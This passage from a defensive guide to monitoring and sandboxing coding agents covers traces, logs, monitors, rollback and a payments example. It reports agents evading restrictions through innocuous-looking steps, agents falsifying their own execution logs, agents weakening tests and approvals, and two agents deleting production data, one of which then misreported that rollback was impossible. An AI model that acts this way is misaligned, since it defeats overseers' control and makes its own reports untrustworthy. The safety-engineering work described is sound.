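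Zheng and colleagues suggest that clearer roles would save time in the third case, but they did not test this. They also report no false-alarm rate, so a developer can't tell from the paper how often the second model would flag something suspicious but harmless, like the old upload script.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions

AgentSight has its own trace format. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording how software behaves, is developing common names for agent records so that a team can run the same search on logs from different harnesses.

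Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. Spans form a tree called a trace. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, an agent's trace has an `invoke_agent` span at the top, with a `chat` span below it for each call to the model and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. For the payments agent, part of the tree might look like this:

```
invoke_agent refund-fixer
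├── chat               the model requests a command
├── execute_tool Bash  the command runs for 14 seconds
└── chat               the model reads the result
```

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define further fields for each span, including the agent's ID and version, the conversation, the model and the number of tokens (the units of text that models process).

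By default, the telemetry leaves out prompts and tool arguments because they can contain sensitive data. The payments team would learn that the agent ran a shell command for 14 seconds, but not that the command was `npm test`. That is enough to investigate a slow session or a high bill. To reconstruct an incident, the team has to turn on content capture, which records the full prompts, arguments and results. The trace still has no span for `send-report.js` unless somebody has also added OpenTelemetry to that script.

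Several coding agents already support the format. OpenTelemetry lists Copilot in VS Code, which exports traces, metrics and events, and Codex, which exports log events and metrics. Claude Code exports metrics and log events, and its traces are in beta. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic also began a public beta of trace export from the platform where developers build their own Claude agents.

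OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. As of 21 August, their status was still "Development", with no official release. In May, Greptime (2026) found no public timeline for a stable version.

In the meantime, names can change. One release replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Under the conventions, existing software should keep sending the old names until the user opts in to the new ones, so two tools in the same company may use different names for the same field. An alert that searches for the old name would miss records from a tool that has switched, without raising an error. The payments team should write down which version each tool uses and test its alerts after every update.

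Adding the conventions to each framework for building agents also takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing whether agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the resulting code.

### Recording, alerting and blocking

A record preserves evidence without affecting the agent's work. An alert notifies a person, usually after the action. A block prevents the action, so the decision to block must be made beforehand. In the test run, the kernel only recorded new processes, while the proxy blocked the connection. The team could add an alert for the first time any program tries to reach an unlisted server.

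A team can record very broadly, but it needs more confidence before it alerts and even more before it blocks, because mistakes become more disruptive at each step. An unnecessary record takes up storage, an unnecessary alert takes a few minutes of someone's attention, and an unnecessary block can stop the agent from finishing its job.

Alerts help when harm develops over several steps and a person can intervene before the last one. They don't help much with a live refund or a leaked key, where a single action does the damage. For such actions, the team needs a limit that applies beforehand, such as a proxy rule or a restricted key.

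### Judging a sequence of actions

Some problems are visible only across several steps. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that edits a test so that it accepts incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, and finally disables the approval for that tool. A reviewer might accept any one of these changes alone, but together they weaken the checks on the agent's work and give the agent more power.

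Rules based on an event history, as in Dogwood or ActPlane, can catch sequences of events that somebody has anticipated. A trajectory monitor is meant to catch others by reviewing everything the agent has done so far and judging whether the agent is heading towards something the user ruled out.

Suppose the developer tells the payments agent not to change the amounts that the tests expect. The agent moves those amounts into a helper file, changes how the helper rounds them and runs the tests, which now pass. The policy permits each step, but a monitor that has the developer's instruction and the whole sequence can detect that the new rounding changed the expected amounts.

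OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a monitor in use. OpenAI gave some staff limited access to a model that can work alone for very long periods, but paused access after the model got around restrictions in some sessions, sometimes through steps that each looked acceptable. Before restoring access, OpenAI trained the model further, built new evaluations from the incidents and added the monitor.

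The monitor checks a session as it runs for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a user's constraint. It can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the actions and decides whether to continue. A false alarm therefore delays the task without ending it. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect these sessions and see when the monitor had intervened.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI reports that all the actions they missed were of low severity. One was a command that would have stopped every process the agent had permission to stop if it had not timed out. If OpenAI rated its severity as low because of the timeout, the rating is little evidence of how much harm a similar command could do if it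 worked and the monitor missed it.

OpenAI gives no detection rate or number of cases, and it notes that the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. In the several weeks after restoring access, the company saw no serious circumvention of its safeguards, though the further training may partly explain this. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately conservative. OpenAI has since been tuning the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions, but it doesn't say how frequent they were.

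A monitor also needs the complete history. Harnesses shorten the context in long sessions, and Liu warns that this can make a session hard to audit if nobody outside the vendor knows how the harness shortens it. In the payments example, a summary might leave out the developer's instruction about expected amounts. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long sessions. A monitor should read the original records and store the user's constraints separately, so that it still has them when the agent loses them.

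### What a useful log needs

An agent that can write to its own log can damage it by accident, for example by deleting old files to free up space. Gertler and colleagues recommend keeping append-only records, which allow additions but no changes, where the agent can't write. The payments team could have the harness send each record to a separate server as soon as the event occurs. If the records are numbered consecutively and the server receives 41 and 43 but not 42, the team knows that record 42 is missing.

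Each record must also identify who acted. The payments agent normally works under the developer's account, so the code server's log may show the developer's name for a commit the agent made. The session identifier in the minimal record solves this if the first record of the session lists the developer, the agent, the model and the harness version.

Secrets need to be masked in logs as well as in the context. If a failing test prints a live key and the team has turned on content capture, the log will contain a copy of the key that may last for years. Many teams send their telemetry through a collector, a program that receives records and passes them on to storage. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) lists redacting sensitive content as one of the collector's tasks. Each masked key should have a distinct placeholder, so that after a leak the team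 knows which key to replace.

Finally, somebody has to read the log. At a small company, one person could receive the alerts and spend half an hour a week looking through a few sessions, including some that triggered no alert.

### Volume, privacy and false alarms

Kernel events accumulate quickly. If the payments test suite opens 10,000 files, and 20 developers' agents each run it 15 times a day, file reads alone produce three million events a day. Most of these reads come from the JavaScript runtime loading its own libraries. The team could record all process starts, file writes and connections, but record reads only in sensitive folders. However, an investigation may later need the missing read records for a file that nobody had thought of as sensitive. One compromise is to keep everything for a week and a reduced version for a year.

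Full records contain source code, customer details and whatever developers type to the agent, and a manager could also use them to monitor staff. The company should limit who can read them and decide in advance when to delete them. The law may require it to keep some records. Gertler and colleagues point out that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. An agent that fixes rounding errors is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that helps decide who gets a loan might.

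False alarms are a problem because serious incidents are rare. Let *p* be the share of sessions with a real problem, *d* the share of those that the monitor detects, and *f* the share of ordinary sessions that it flags by mistake. The share of alerts that are real is then:

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose 2 sessions in 1,000 have a real problem, and the monitor detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It produces about 20 false alerts and 2 real ones per 1,000 sessions, so about 8% of alerts are real. A person who dismisses eleven false alerts for each real one will probably start to skim them, as users did with permission prompts. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise the share of real alerts to about 47%, while catching every real problem at the original 2% rate would raise it only to about 9%.

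### Checking the harness against other records

Many teams have only the harness's log, because it comes with the product and is the easiest to read. But the harness both carries out the agent's actions and logs them, so a bug in it can affect both the actions and the log. An agent that can influence the harness may also be able to influence the log.

Gertler and colleagues cite an independent investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which agents interfered with their own execution records. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, some recorded commands differed from those that had run. The discrepancies were small. The investigators also found attempts to alter earlier entries but could not establish that any had succeeded. The agents were being tested without the safeguards of OpenAI's products, so the 7% is not an estimate for ordinary coding sessions. The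 finding does show that append-only storage isn't enough, since it also preserves entries that were false when they were written.

The kernel records events independently of the harness, but these events are hard to interpret without the harness's account. If the payments agent edits the rounding code, the kernel records a write to a file in `src`, whether the edit fixes the bug or makes it worse. Zheng and colleagues make the same point by comparing an agent that writes a data analysis script with one that writes a malicious program. The developer's request and the model's responses provide the missing context, although a model's stated reason for an action may not be the real one.

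The two kinds of record are therefore most useful when a program compares them. The upload script would pass this comparison because it descends from a command that the harness recorded. The team should investigate if the harness recorded `npm test` but the kernel recorded a different command starting at that moment, or if a process in the sandbox can't be traced to a recorded tool call. A fixed rule can find both mismatches without judging the agent's intentions.

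A company whose agent runs on a vendor's servers usually can't observe the kernel there, but it can compare the harness's log with records from its own services, such as the code server's list of pushes. For refunds, the payment provider's records may be better evidence than kernel events, because they are independent of the harness and include the customer and the amount.

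## How the controls limit damage from agent errors

File limits, action rules, network limits and context filtering each stop some mistakes and miss others. How much damage a mistake does depends on which control acts first and whether the team can undo what gets through. The examples below use the payments policy on a laptop where Claude Code's sandbox has started and the repository contains the folder of customer exports.

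### Four mistakes in the payments project

The agent writes a script to delete old build files, but a variable in it is empty, so the delete command targets the developer's whole `work` folder. Claude Code runs the script without an approval prompt, and the kernel blocks every deletion outside the payments repository. The developer's other projects survive, and the "permission denied" errors in the output show what the script tried to delete. If the sandbox had failed to start and Claude Code had continued with a warning, the script would have deleted those projects, and the developer would have needed a laptop backup to restore them.

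Under the payments policy, the kernel allows deletions inside the repository. Suppose the agent mistakes the folder `test/cases` for generated output and deletes it. The folder holds 40 committed test files and six that the developer wrote this morning. `git status` lists the 40 missing files, and Git can restore them. It doesn't list the other six, because Git never recorded them, and the test suite may still pass with fewer tests. A kernel log would give the names of the six files but not their contents, so the developer has to write them again unless the laptop has a recent snapshot. Cowork's no-delete mode would have prevented the loss. An ActPlane rule against deleting tests would also have prevented it, if somebody had written one, although ActPlane missed 28 of 106 unsafe outcomes on one benchmark.

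In the third mistake, the agent tries to upload a failing test's output to a public text-sharing site to link to it in the bug report. The output includes 200 rows from the customer exports. The site isn't on the proxy's allowlist, so Claude Code asks the developer, who declines. The site receives nothing, but the model provider already has the rows because they were in the agent's context. If the team had left the exports out of the sandbox, there would have been no rows to send. If the developer had approved the request in a hurry, the proxy's log would show the site and the time. The team could then notify the customers and ask the site to delete the page, but it could not recall copies other people had made.

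The fourth mistake happens after the agent has fixed the bug. The company asks it to pay 4,000 customers the one cent each is owed, and gives it a refund tool. The tool takes an amount in dollars, but the agent thinks it takes cents and enters 1. Each request goes to an approved service and names the right customer, and $1 is far below the $500 limit in the company's Cedar rule, so the policy engine and the proxy let it through. The payment service's cap of $100 a day is the first control to act, and it stops the agent after 100 refunds. The company overpays by $99, instead of the $3,960 it would have overpaid without the cap.

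The payment provider's records are the quickest way to find this mistake, because they show $100 in refunds when the team expected to refund the same customers $1 in total. The company can ask each customer to return the extra 99 cents, but it will probably write off such small amounts. A rule limiting each refund in this job to one cent would have blocked the first request, but someone would have had to write that rule for a job that might run only once.

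### Calculating the expected damage

If mistake *i* has probability *p*ᵢ per session and causes a loss *L*ᵢ, the expected damage per session is:

*p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + *p*₃*L*₃ + *p*₄*L*₄

The probabilities and most of the losses in this table are illustrative. The refund losses come from the example above.

| Mistake | Without controls | Expected damage | With controls | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
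| Deletes files outside the workspace | 1 in 1,000 × $3,000 | $3.00 | 1 in 100,000 × $3,000 | $0.03 |
| Deletes the wrong files inside it | 4 in 1,000 × $500 | $2.00 | 4 in 1,000 × $50 | $0.20 |
| Sends customer data to an unapproved host | 1 in 2,000 × $40,000 | $20.00 | 1 in 100,000 × $40,000 | $0.40 |
| Makes harmful but permitted refunds | 1 in 1,000 × $3,960 | $3.96 | 1 in 1,000 × $99 | $0.10 |
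| Total | | $28.96 | | $0.73 |

The sandbox and the proxy make a loss less likely, while snapshots and the spending cap only reduce its size. Customer data accounts for more than half of the remaining damage, so the team should address it next, for example by replacing the exports with invented records.

The controls save about $28 a session here, which also limits how much inconvenience they are worth. If a developer's time costs $1 a minute, controls that waste half an hour per session cost more than they save.

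Losses are much easier to estimate than probabilities. A team that has seen no leaks in 500 sessions can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.6%, which is 12 times the rate in the table, but a cap of $100 a day limits the loss however often the agent makes the mistake. The average loss can be low even when the largest possible loss is one the company could not survive, so the team should check the largest possible loss in each row as well as the total.

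### When two controls fail together

Adding the rows is valid even if the mistakes tend to happen together. Multiplying the failure rates of two controls requires them to fail independently. Suppose a file rule hides the customer exports and a proxy blocks unapproved hosts, and each fails in 1 session in 100. The chance that both fail is:

P(both fail) = P(file rule fails) × P(proxy fails, given that the file rule has failed)

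If the failures are independent, the second factor is still 1 in 100, and both controls fail in 1 session in 10,000. But suppose half of each control's failures come from one shared cause, such as a settings file that doesn't load. Let *c* be the probability of the shared failure, and *a* and *b* the probabilities that each control fails for its own reasons in the remaining sessions:

P(both fail) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*ab*

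Here *c* is 0.005, and *a* and *b* are each about 0.005. Both controls then fail together in about 1 session in 200, which is 50 times the rate calculated by multiplication. Making only the proxy more reliable would hardly help, because almost all the joint failures come from *c*.

A sandbox can still work when a permission model fails, and vice versa, which is what Gertler and colleagues mean when they write that the two "fail independently". But the failures can be correlated. In Claude Code, one settings file can hold the permission rules, the sandbox's file limits and its list of domains, so one bad edit can weaken all three. The way a harness loads such a file can also cause failures. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code running code before the user had agreed to trust a folder. Anthropic fixed these problems by making Claude Code wait for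 the user's agreement before processing the project's settings.

GitLab's `agent-config.yml` carries a similar risk. If someone changes one line to select a container image without the sandbox runtime, GitLab doesn't apply the file or network limits for anyone who runs agents on the project. For such images, GitLab suggests either installing the runtime or restricting traffic with a firewall on the machine that runs the job. The firewall is configured separately, so a mistake in `agent-config.yml` doesn't disable it.

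Two controls can also depend on the same service. A team might count "no internet access" and "approved packages only" as two controls, but if one registry server enforces both, a flaw in that server can defeat both, as it did in OpenAI's July 2026 incident.

### Anthropic's three designs and NVIDIA's guidance

Anthropic chose a different kind of isolation for each of its three agent products, largely because it expects different things of their users.

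In claude.ai, the code runs in a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The user doesn't have to judge any commands, and a mistaken deletion affects only files in that container. Anthropic mainly wanted to protect its own systems and keep customers' sessions apart. The drawback is that the agent has no lasting workspace and could not work directly in the payments repository.

Claude Code is for developers, who need the agent to use their files and tools. Anthropic assumes they can read a shell command and understand its risk, so it combines a sandbox with requests for approval. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch for signs that the agent is going wrong instead of checking each step. Anthropic's approval figures suggest that this design relies too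 much on its users. Anthropic also warns that drift becomes harder to notice as agents write more complex commands or work in groups.

Cowork is for office workers, who may not know what a shell command does. Anthropic therefore runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, so that containment does not depend on the user's judgement. The user's credentials stay outside the machine, which gets a limited token for each session that Anthropic can revoke separately. The agent can still damage files in the mounted folder, and connectors let it reach outside services.

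The AI Red Team at the chip company NVIDIA, which tests systems by attacking them, has published a list of controls for coding agents. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* requires three controls and recommends six more. Anthropic's designs meet them to different degrees:

| Control | Status | Anthropic's products |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access except to known destinations | Required | Claude Code's sandbox asks about new domains; Cowork has an allowlist |
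| Block writes outside the workspace | Required | Claude Code's sandbox does this for commands; Cowork mounts only certain folders |
| Block all changes to agent configuration files, with no option to approve them | Required | Claude Code's sandbox stops commands from changing its settings, but a user can approve a change by the file tools |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | claude.ai and Cowork do; Claude Code does not by default |
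| Sandbox the whole development environment, including hooks and MCP servers | Recommended | Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only commands; Cowork runs local MCP servers on the host |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | Cowork does; claude.ai uses gVisor; Claude Code shares the host's kernel |
| Ask again each time an action needs an exception | Recommended | Claude Code remembers a domain once the user has approved it |
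| Keep secrets outside and inject them | Recommended | Cowork keeps credentials on the host; commands in Claude Code can inherit them |
| Clear out code and secrets that build up in the sandbox | Recommended | claude.ai's file system lasts for one session; Claude Code works in permanent folders |

NVIDIA wrote the list mainly to address prompt injection. It excludes harm from inaccurate output, which it treats as the user's responsibility. The required controls still help with two of the four mistakes, because they block writes and connections whatever causes them. They don't help with the deleted tests, because NVIDIA's suggested policy lets the agent read and write in its workspace without approval, apart from configuration files. They don't help with the wrong refunds either, so the payments team also needs snapshots and a spending cap.

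The two companies also disagree about exceptions. NVIDIA would deny most other actions by default and let a user approve them case by case, except for some company-wide prohibitions that no approval can override. Anthropic thinks Cowork's users should not have to make such decisions. If the prompts are rare enough for people to read them, NVIDIA's approach suits the payments developers better, because their builds sometimes need access to a new server.

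### Two agents that deleted production data

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a service for building software with AI, deleted data from a customer's production database, which holds a live system's records. The customer, Jason Lemkin, had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told him a rollback would not work, but that he managed to recover the data. The freeze did not remove the agent's permission to change the production database while working in development.

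Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones. With that separation, the same mistake would have destroyed only development data. Replit's chief executive also announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. The Stack quotes him saying that the company had backups and a one-click restore, which contradicts what the agent had told Lemkin. After an incident, a team should check the product's documentation for recovery options rather than ask the agent. Replit now lets users restore a daily backup of a production database after they type the word "restore". Replit keeps the data that is newer than the backup, but users need help from support to get it back.

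In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single request deleted the production database and the volume's backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

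TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the backups were on the same volume as the live data, that Railway's interface did not prompt for confirmation, and that the agent's access tokens worked across environments. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that PocketOS eventually got its data back, and warns that some details come from the chatbot's own account.

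A file sandbox on the developer's computer would not have stopped that request, because the deletion happened on Railway's servers. A token that worked only in staging would have stopped it. A proxy could have too, if its rules distinguished deletions from the requests the agent needed. A backup on separate storage would not have prevented the deletion but would probably have shortened the outage. If a database has a 1 in 1,000 chance of loss and its backup has a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of losing both is 1 in 100,000 if the losses are independent. If both are on one volume, a single request that deletes the volume destroys both, so the backup gives no protection against that request.

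Both accounts come largely from the people who lost the data or from the companies involved, and neither case shows how often such mistakes happen. In both cases, an agent doing development or staging work had permission to destroy production data. The payments team can check for this by listing every credential the agent can reach and the most destructive request each one permits.

### Restoring files and processes

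Git is the simplest way to recover from the deleted tests, but it restores only committed work. The developer could commit the six new files before starting the agent, or give the agent a separate copy of the repository. The agent needs write access to `.git` to make commits, so it could damage the history on the laptop. A copy on the code server protects against that, as long as the agent cannot delete or overwrite it.

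A snapshot records a whole file system at one moment, including files that Git ignores. A checkpoint can also save running processes and their memory. If the payments tests use a database running on the laptop, restoring the files alone would not bring back data that the database held in memory.

Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, describe a system that makes checkpoints automatically between an agent's steps:

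1. The agent finishes its tool calls and sends the results to the model. A proxy forwards them and notes that a turn has ended.
2. A monitor that uses eBPF checks which files, processes and memory have changed since the last checkpoint. It ignores most temporary changes, such as a process that has already ended.
3. Crab saves the files, the processes, both or neither, while the agent waits for the model.
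4. If the model answers before Crab has finished, the proxy holds the answer until the checkpoint is complete.

Wu and colleagues tested this on tasks that each agent had already completed successfully. They replayed the recorded runs, crashed each one once at a random point and restored it. The table gives the percentage of runs that still ended correctly.

| Agent and benchmark | Conversation only | Conversation and files | Crab |
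|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on Terminal-Bench | 13% | 28% | 100% |
| iFlow-cli on Terminal-Bench | 8% | 42% | 100% |
| SWE-agent on SWE-bench | 9% | 100% | 100% |

Terminal-Bench tasks often depend on programs that keep running in the background, so restoring the files was not enough. Restoring them was sufficient for SWE-bench, which consists mostly of fixing bugs in code, as in the payments project. A team whose agent only edits code and runs tests may therefore need nothing more complicated than file system snapshots.

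Restarting each task also gave correct results every time, but took up to 1.67 times as long as a run without a crash. Saving everything after every turn was correct too, but took up to 3.78 times as long when 96 sandboxes shared one machine. Crab stayed within 1.9% of the crash-free time, mainly because between 70% and 87% of turns left nothing to save. When the researchers checked 2,063 turns by hand, they found that the monitor had missed no changes and reported a few unnecessary ones.

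Recovering from an agent's mistake is harder than recovering from a crash. After a crash, the latest checkpoint is usually the right one to restore. But if the agent deleted the tests an hour ago, the latest checkpoint doesn't contain them either, so the developer has to find an older one and may lose an hour of good work by restoring it. The team loses less work if it notices the mistake sooner.

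Wu and colleagues also estimated how much time a rollback tool would have saved in two runs where an agent undid its own mistakes. They replaced the cleanup steps in the recordings with a one-second rollback, which reduced one run from 434 seconds to 307 and the other from 918 to 891. The agents never had the tool, so the estimate assumes they would have used it at the right time and picked the right checkpoint.

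Rollback may soon be fast enough for routine use. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a sandbox that restores files and processes together by switching file system layers while it runs, and aims to do so within milliseconds. It also notes that some popular agent frameworks save only the agent's own state, and restoring that state does not undo what a command did to the system.

### Payments and messages cannot be rolled back

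A checkpoint covers only the machine it was made on. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) compares several kinds of checkpoint and finds that restoring one doesn't change outside services, even if it saved the whole machine. If the payments team restores the sandbox to a point before the 100 wrong refunds, the files on the laptop return to their earlier state, but the customers still have the money, and any email the agent sent is still in the recipient's inbox.

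Restoring can make the damage worse, because the restored agent has no memory of the refunds and may issue them again. Crab avoids some repetition by saving the model's earlier answers and returning them to the restored agent until it has caught up, without repeating the actions. This works after a crash, when the aim is to continue the same run, but not after a mistake, when the team wants the agent to do something different.

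*ACRFence* (2026) proposes keeping a separate log of tool calls that cannot be undone. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log. If the call is equivalent to a logged one, the agent gets the logged result and the new call doesn't run. If the amount or the recipient has changed, ACRFence blocks the call and requires the agent to start a new branch explicitly. The model can get the comparison wrong, so a payments company should also use a fixed check that doesn't rely on a model. Many payment providers accept an idempotency key, an identifier that lets them recognise a repeated request. If the refund tool builds this key from the order number and the reason for the refund, the provider can recognise the second request even when the agent has no record of the first.

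The usual remedy for a completed action is compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a charge after a wrong refund or a correction after a wrong email. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) treats compensation as a separate layer above checkpoints and mentions SagaLLM, a system that provides it for agents. Compensation depends on other people, and a customer may have closed the account that needs to be charged. A correction also can't undo the disclosure of customer data to people who read the first email.

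Delaying the agent's actions helps more. If the company holds an agent's emails for ten minutes and its refunds until the end of the day, a person or a fixed rule can cancel them before they go out, though customers would wait a few hours longer for a one-cent refund. A rule that compares the day's total refunds with the expected total would have caught all 100 wrong refunds.

### Testing the limits with harmless probes

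GitLab observes that sandbox rules are simple to state but easy to get wrong. It suggests testing the sandbox with a flow (its term for a job that an agent carries out) that prints evidence of its own limits. Because the flow runs under those limits, its output shows what the sandbox did, not just what the settings file contains.

The payments team can do the same by turning its dummy-secret test into a longer script for the agent to run:

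```sh
check() {          # name, expected result, command
  name=$1; expected=$2; shift 2
  if "$@" >/dev/null 2>&1; then got=allowed; else got=refused; fi
  echo "$name: expected $expected, got $got"
}
check "write in project"   allowed touch src/probe.tmp
check "write in home"      refused touch "$HOME/probe.tmp"
check "read dummy secret"  refused cat secrets.env
check "reach registry"     allowed curl -fsS -m 10 https://registry.npmjs.org/
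check "reach other server" refused curl -fsS -m 10 https://example.com/
```

Even if every probe succeeds, the script only creates two empty files, reads an invented secret and loads a public web page. If Claude Code asks about the last server, the tester should decline.

The two actions that should succeed matter as much as the others. If the laptop has no internet connection, "reach other server" shows a refusal and looks like a pass, but "reach registry" also fails, which reveals the problem. A missing `secrets.env` would also look like a refusal. The team should therefore first run the script outside the sandbox, where all five lines should say "allowed", then delete the two files and run it inside.

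On GitLab, the script has to run as part of the flow, because commands under `setup_script` run before the sandbox starts. Probes placed there would show everything as allowed even if the sandbox works. GitLab also applies its sandbox only if the image includes the runtime, the session runs on a GitLab runner and the job can create the necessary namespaces, so the team should test every image and type of runner it uses.

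The script tests only shell commands, so the team has to test the file tools separately and send each MCP server a harmless request that the policy forbids. For refunds, the team can use the provider's test system to request one refund just above the single-refund limit, then several small ones that together exceed the daily cap.

Turning off one control at a time shows whether the others depend on it. Using a repository that contains only invented data, the team could remove the rule that hides `secrets.env` and check that the proxy still blocks the unapproved server. The team could then try to run Claude Code on a machine without bubblewrap, where it should fail to start if `failIfUnavailable` is set. If changing one setting switches several probes from "refused" to "allowed", the controls they test share a point of failure.

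The team should also test recovery. It can delete a folder from a spare copy of the repository and time how long it takes to restore everything, including files that Git doesn't track. It can also restore last night's database backup to an empty server and count the records. It should check whether the agent can reach any credential that would let it delete that backup.
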